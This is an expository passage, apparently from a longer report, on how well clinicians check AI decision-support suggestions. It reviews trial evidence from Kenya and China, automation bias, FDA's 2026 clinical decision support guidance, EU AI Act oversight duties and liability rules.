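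After adjustment, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction changed because the analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

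The panel again rated the records, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when clinicians had the tool. Better decisions may have prevented a few failures that the trial was too small to detect. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, and some harms, such as those of untreated high blood pressure, take much longer than 14 days to appear. But the trial found no clear improvement in how clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure, or in how they prescribed antibiotics for fever. Unlike in the earlier study, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

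The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Penda received computing credits and technical advice from OpenAI, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### A chatbot that prepares specialist visits

A trial at two Chinese hospitals tested a different use of language models, in which patients talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with a member of staff, or go straight to the specialist. The chatbot questioned patients for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who went straight to the specialist.

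Tao and colleagues wanted to know whether the 111 specialists simply adopted the chatbot's text. They took 876 clinical notes and trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell which patients had used the chatbot. Its F1 score was 0.57, which was no better than chance. (This score combines how many of the chatbot group's notes the classifier found with how often it was right when it assigned a note to that group. A perfect score is 1.)

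The result is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, because the report's wording would probably have made specialists' notes easy to recognise if they had often pasted it in. But the researchers deliberately made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone. Specialists might behave differently if the same text appeared in the electronic record, beside an empty note.

The result also does not show that anyone checked the report. A specialist could accept "probable asthma" without question and write "asthma" in her usual style, leaving little for the classifier to detect. The researchers also found no clear difference in how many diagnoses, tests and treatments the notes contained, but these counts do not distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones.

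The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases. They clearly disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases for any part of the report, and in the rest the specialist had left that part of the note blank. The two therefore agreed in more than 90% of the notes that allowed a comparison. This could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that specialists tended to accept its diagnoses, or both. Producing reports for the comparison group but hiding them from the specialists, as in the simulated Spanish consultations, would have shown how often specialists reached the same diagnosis on their own.

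Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, which is too short to check it against a source. They could still have questioned the patient about it afterwards, but they had less time for this because consultations were more than a minute shorter. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature. This makes it more important to know what happened when those suggestions were wrong, but the main results don't report those cases separately.

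### Usage logs, incident reports and legal claims

A usage log could record part of a check directly, such as whether a doctor opened the cited guideline before prescribing, but not whether she read it. The main results from Penda and the Chinese hospitals include little data of this kind. Penda's software logged 155,450 responses in the AI group during the first study. Clinicians rated 12.5% of them and gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of those they rated. This suggests that they liked many of the responses, but their opinion of the unrated ones is unknown. The results also don't include how often clinicians opened the optional yellow warnings.

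Staff at Penda filed 12 safety reports during the first study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug.

Two of the reports described patients who died. An infant in the AI group had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the software produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the display was still unreliable. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The software had recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely, but it was hidden from the clinician, who had no access to the tool. Following the alerts might have prevented both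 deaths, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

The randomised trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

A malpractice claim can take years to reach a judgment, and many end in a confidential settlement, so court records are a poor guide to the safety of tools that hospitals introduced in 2025 or 2026. Patients can also sue only if they or their lawyers suspect a mistake, and they may not know that their doctor used a language model.

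### How often authorised devices are tested on patient outcomes

Few AI devices have gone through a trial like Penda's. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and 12 had posted results. Three devices, or 0.2% of the total, had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

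This count covers AI devices of every kind, many of which analyse medical images, so it doesn't measure the evidence for language models. Some devices may not need such a trial. Software that sharpens a scan affects a patient's survival only indirectly, and a test of image quality may be enough. The search could also have missed trials that didn't name the device. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that an authorised product has improved patients' health in a trial.

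The count also leaves out tools that aren't on the FDA's list. Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult was outside its remit, yet the tool has been tested in a larger outcome trial than most authorised devices have.

### What observation misses

Hospitals can observe whether a clinician accepted a suggestion much more easily than whether she checked it. Suppose 95 of every 100 suggestions are right. One doctor accepts all 100 without checking them. Another checks each one, accepts the 95 that are right and rejects three of the five that are wrong. Their acceptance rates are 100% and 97%, and a manager who saw only these figures could easily attribute the difference to chance. The second doctor prevented three errors, but the log doesn't show which two of her 97 acceptances were mistakes.

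Errors that nobody notices are also missing from incident reports. If a clinician and the software both overlook a disease, there is no alert to override and probably no reason to file a report. The patient may recover, go elsewhere or return months later with what looks like a new problem. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading sign of the quality of their treatment. In the first Penda study, patients were less likely to do so after a prescription that physicians judged inappropriate (7.9%) than after an appropriate one (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt they had received the medicine they needed.

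Successes are easier to notice and remember than missed diagnoses. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer at Penda heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it "on any other day". She may be right, but nobody can collect similar stories about murmurs that both she and the software missed.

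A hospital can find some of these errors by asking independent clinicians to review a random sample of visits, including those without an alert, as Penda did. It can also hide the model's output in some visits to learn what clinicians would have decided without it. Reviewers who read only the record will miss errors that left no trace there, such as a failure to listen for a heart murmur.

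## What regulators require clinicians to be able to review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check its recommendations themselves. Software that doesn't qualify is a device, and FDA can require its developer to show that it is safe and effective. In January 2026, FDA changed part of its position on what clinicians must be able to check.

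### Four criteria for exemption

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria in the statute. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
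3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. (Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.)
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

Unlike the statute, FDA's guidance isn't binding, so a developer can meet the fourth criterion without following it. FDA recommends that the developer state the software's purpose, users and patients, and list the required inputs. The developer should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the data it used. FDA also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected in the data.

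Most of this is transparency about the system as a whole, but FDA also expects some explanation of each recommendation. One of its examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA considers it a device, partly because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. FDA doesn't ask for evidence that such an explanation is faithful, and it doesn't specifically ask for findings that count against a suggested diagnosis.

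The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends, and the developer doesn't have to show that clinicians review anything. FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

### What FDA changed in 2026

The earlier guidance, FDA (2022), was stricter about software that gives one answer or supports urgent decisions.

| Issue | September 2022 | January 2026 |
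|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
| Risk scores | Fail the third criterion | FDA may not enforce the rules for some longer-term scores, but will for a prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours |
| Repeated measurements | Form a pattern, so the software fails the first criterion | The same, but routine vital signs from separate visits generally don't form a pattern |
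| Time-critical use | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Account of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

FDA published the new guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January. A National Law Review article had pointed out that the first version removed most of the language about time-critical software from the third criterion but kept it in at least one place, perhaps by mistake. The reissued version corrected this, although several examples still describe urgent alerts as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". The correction makes little practical difference, because FDA still thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation.

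FDA's change on single recommendations matters more. In 2022, FDA warned that users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, and it classed software that picked one specific cancer drug as a device. In 2026, it removed that warning and listed very similar software as an example of what is exempt. It still warns that urgency makes automation bias worse. Both versions of the guidance cite the same 2004 conference paper on automation bias, so new evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. But lists may not be much safer, since radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues often followed a ranked list whose first diagnosis was wrong.

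The new guidance also recommends that developers put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. This makes it a little more feasible to check a prediction, because a doctor with two minutes can't use forty pages of validation results.

### A diagnostic chat tool and a sepsis flag

Suppose a company sells doctors a chat tool that returns a ranked list of diagnoses with references, and a doctor pastes in the notes on the breathless 72-year-old woman. Her symptoms, a single laboratory result and a radiologist's written report all count as medical information. If the tool also analysed the scan itself, it would be a device.

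The ranked list meets the third criterion. If the tool gave only "pulmonary embolism", FDA's policy of not enforcing the rules would apply only if other diagnoses were highly improbable, and heart failure isn't improbable in this patient's case. Nobody at the company sees the notes, so the model's output would in effect determine when the alternatives are improbable enough to leave out. The doctor would have to check that exclusion without seeing the alternatives on screen.

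The fourth criterion is harder to apply. The company can describe its tests and say that a language model searches the literature and writes the answer, but it can't test every question a doctor might ask. The FDA wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching her results to the criteria in a guideline. A chat tool can write out such a match, but the text may not reflect how the tool reached its answer.

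The company might also state that the tool isn't for emergencies. This would help its case for exemption, because FDA asks whether the developer intends the software for time-critical decisions. Emergency doctors might use it anyway, and the company's statement wouldn't give them any more time to check it.

The second product searches notes and laboratory results every hour and alerts a nurse when it detects sepsis. FDA lists this kind of alert as a device. Links to the lactate result and the relevant note would help the nurse check the alert but wouldn't exempt the software. If the software also analysed hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings, it would fail the first criterion too, because FDA treats such readings as a pattern. But software that flags a low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can be exempt.

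FDA therefore oversees the sepsis flag partly because the nurse has little time to check it, whereas the chat tool may reach doctors without FDA's review because they are assumed to be able to check it themselves. This division would make sense if doctors caught most wrong suggestions, but the experiments give little reason to assume they do. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the language models that clinicians already use have not had that kind of review.

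### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. It contains 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, and FDA set a deadline of 19 October for comments.

The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The first is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and the second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The chat tool would be low on the first scale but high on the second, because a wrong answer about an embolism could kill the patient.

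The law firm Covington points out that the paper leaves open which generative AI products are devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. The chat tool might therefore never come under the new scheme.

For products that do, FDA is considering an assessment of competence "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes this as benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Unlike a newly qualified doctor, a device may depend on another company's model that changes overnight, and FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models that device manufacturers could refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it wouldn't authorise the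 model for any medical use. The manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Some uncertainty is unavoidable. If a developer tests 300 cases and finds no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 ÷ 300), or up to 1,000 errors in 100,000 uses. Checking a sample of outputs after release could reveal a problem on this scale.

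Provider groups argue that developers should be responsible for how their products perform. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The argument partly applies to decision support too, because a developer can compare errors across hospitals and correct the model, which a doctor treating individual patients can't do. But the developer can't control whether a hospital's records are complete or whether its nurses have time to respond to alerts, so hospitals would need to keep some of the responsibility.

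### European duties and dates

The European Union has no exemption like the American one. Its medical device rules generally require an independent body to assess software that its maker intends to be used to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, even if a doctor can review every recommendation. If the software uses AI, needing this assessment also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use can fall outside both sets of duties, even if doctors use it for diagnosis.

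Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is mainly a duty to make information available, and the instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output.

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring that a check be feasible. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include time, but the Act sets no minimum time for a check, so a hospital could assign a trained doctor to oversee the chat tool and still book a patient every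 ten minutes. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that a check must catch.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask the organisation using the system what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include emergency triage of patients, but not most diagnostic software, which is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device. The breathless woman could probably invoke Article 86 if AI had placed her low in an emergency department's queue, but not if it had suggested the wrong diagnosis to her doctor. Because the right belongs to the patient and applies after the decision, it doesn't help the doctor check a suggestion beforehand.

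These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply directly, so developers may face different duties by 2028.

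### Source attributes in health records

Since 1 January 2025, a separate rule from the US health department has required companies that sell certified electronic health records to let users see 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supply with the record. The attributes include the tool's intended use, inputs, training data, validation and performance. The rule does not always cover a tool that a hospital buys separately, even if it appears on the same screen as the record.

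The source attributes would help a committee decide whether to buy a sepsis alert, but a nurse can't use them to find out why the alert flagged a particular patient. The rule doesn't require the company to find out whether anyone opens the list of attributes.

In December 2025, the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider plan to reduce burdens on health-record companies. The proposal doesn't itself repeal the requirement, but a hospital buying software now can't count on it staying in force. The hospital could ask for the same list in its purchase contract, along with a promise to report changes to the model.

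### Who is liable when the check fails

None of these rules makes the developer automatically liable when a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion. In an American malpractice case, a court usually asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have in the same situation. Suppose a doctor starts an anticoagulant because the chat tool suggests an embolism, and the patient has a serious bleed. If the record contained a clear scan from the day before, the doctor will have trouble defending her decision, because she could have found the scan in under a minute.

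The case is harder if the tool cited a real trial but misreported its results. The reference was on the doctor's screen, but she might have had to read the whole paper to find the mistake. A court would have to consider whether a reasonable doctor would have read it, so the time a check takes could matter more in court than under most of the disclosure rules. The developer can argue that it told doctors to verify every answer. The American exemption encourages such instructions, because exempt software must leave clinicians relying mainly on their own judgement.

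The patient might also sue the developer, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. The FDA's most demanding form of approval can block many state-law claims against a developer, but most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that usually doesn't. Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for their own failures, such as using a sepsis alert on children after testing it only on adults.

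European patients will soon have a clearer claim against developers. A new EU product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if the patient shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. National law still governs the doctor's negligence, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so who pays when both the software and the doctor were wrong will continue to vary between countries.
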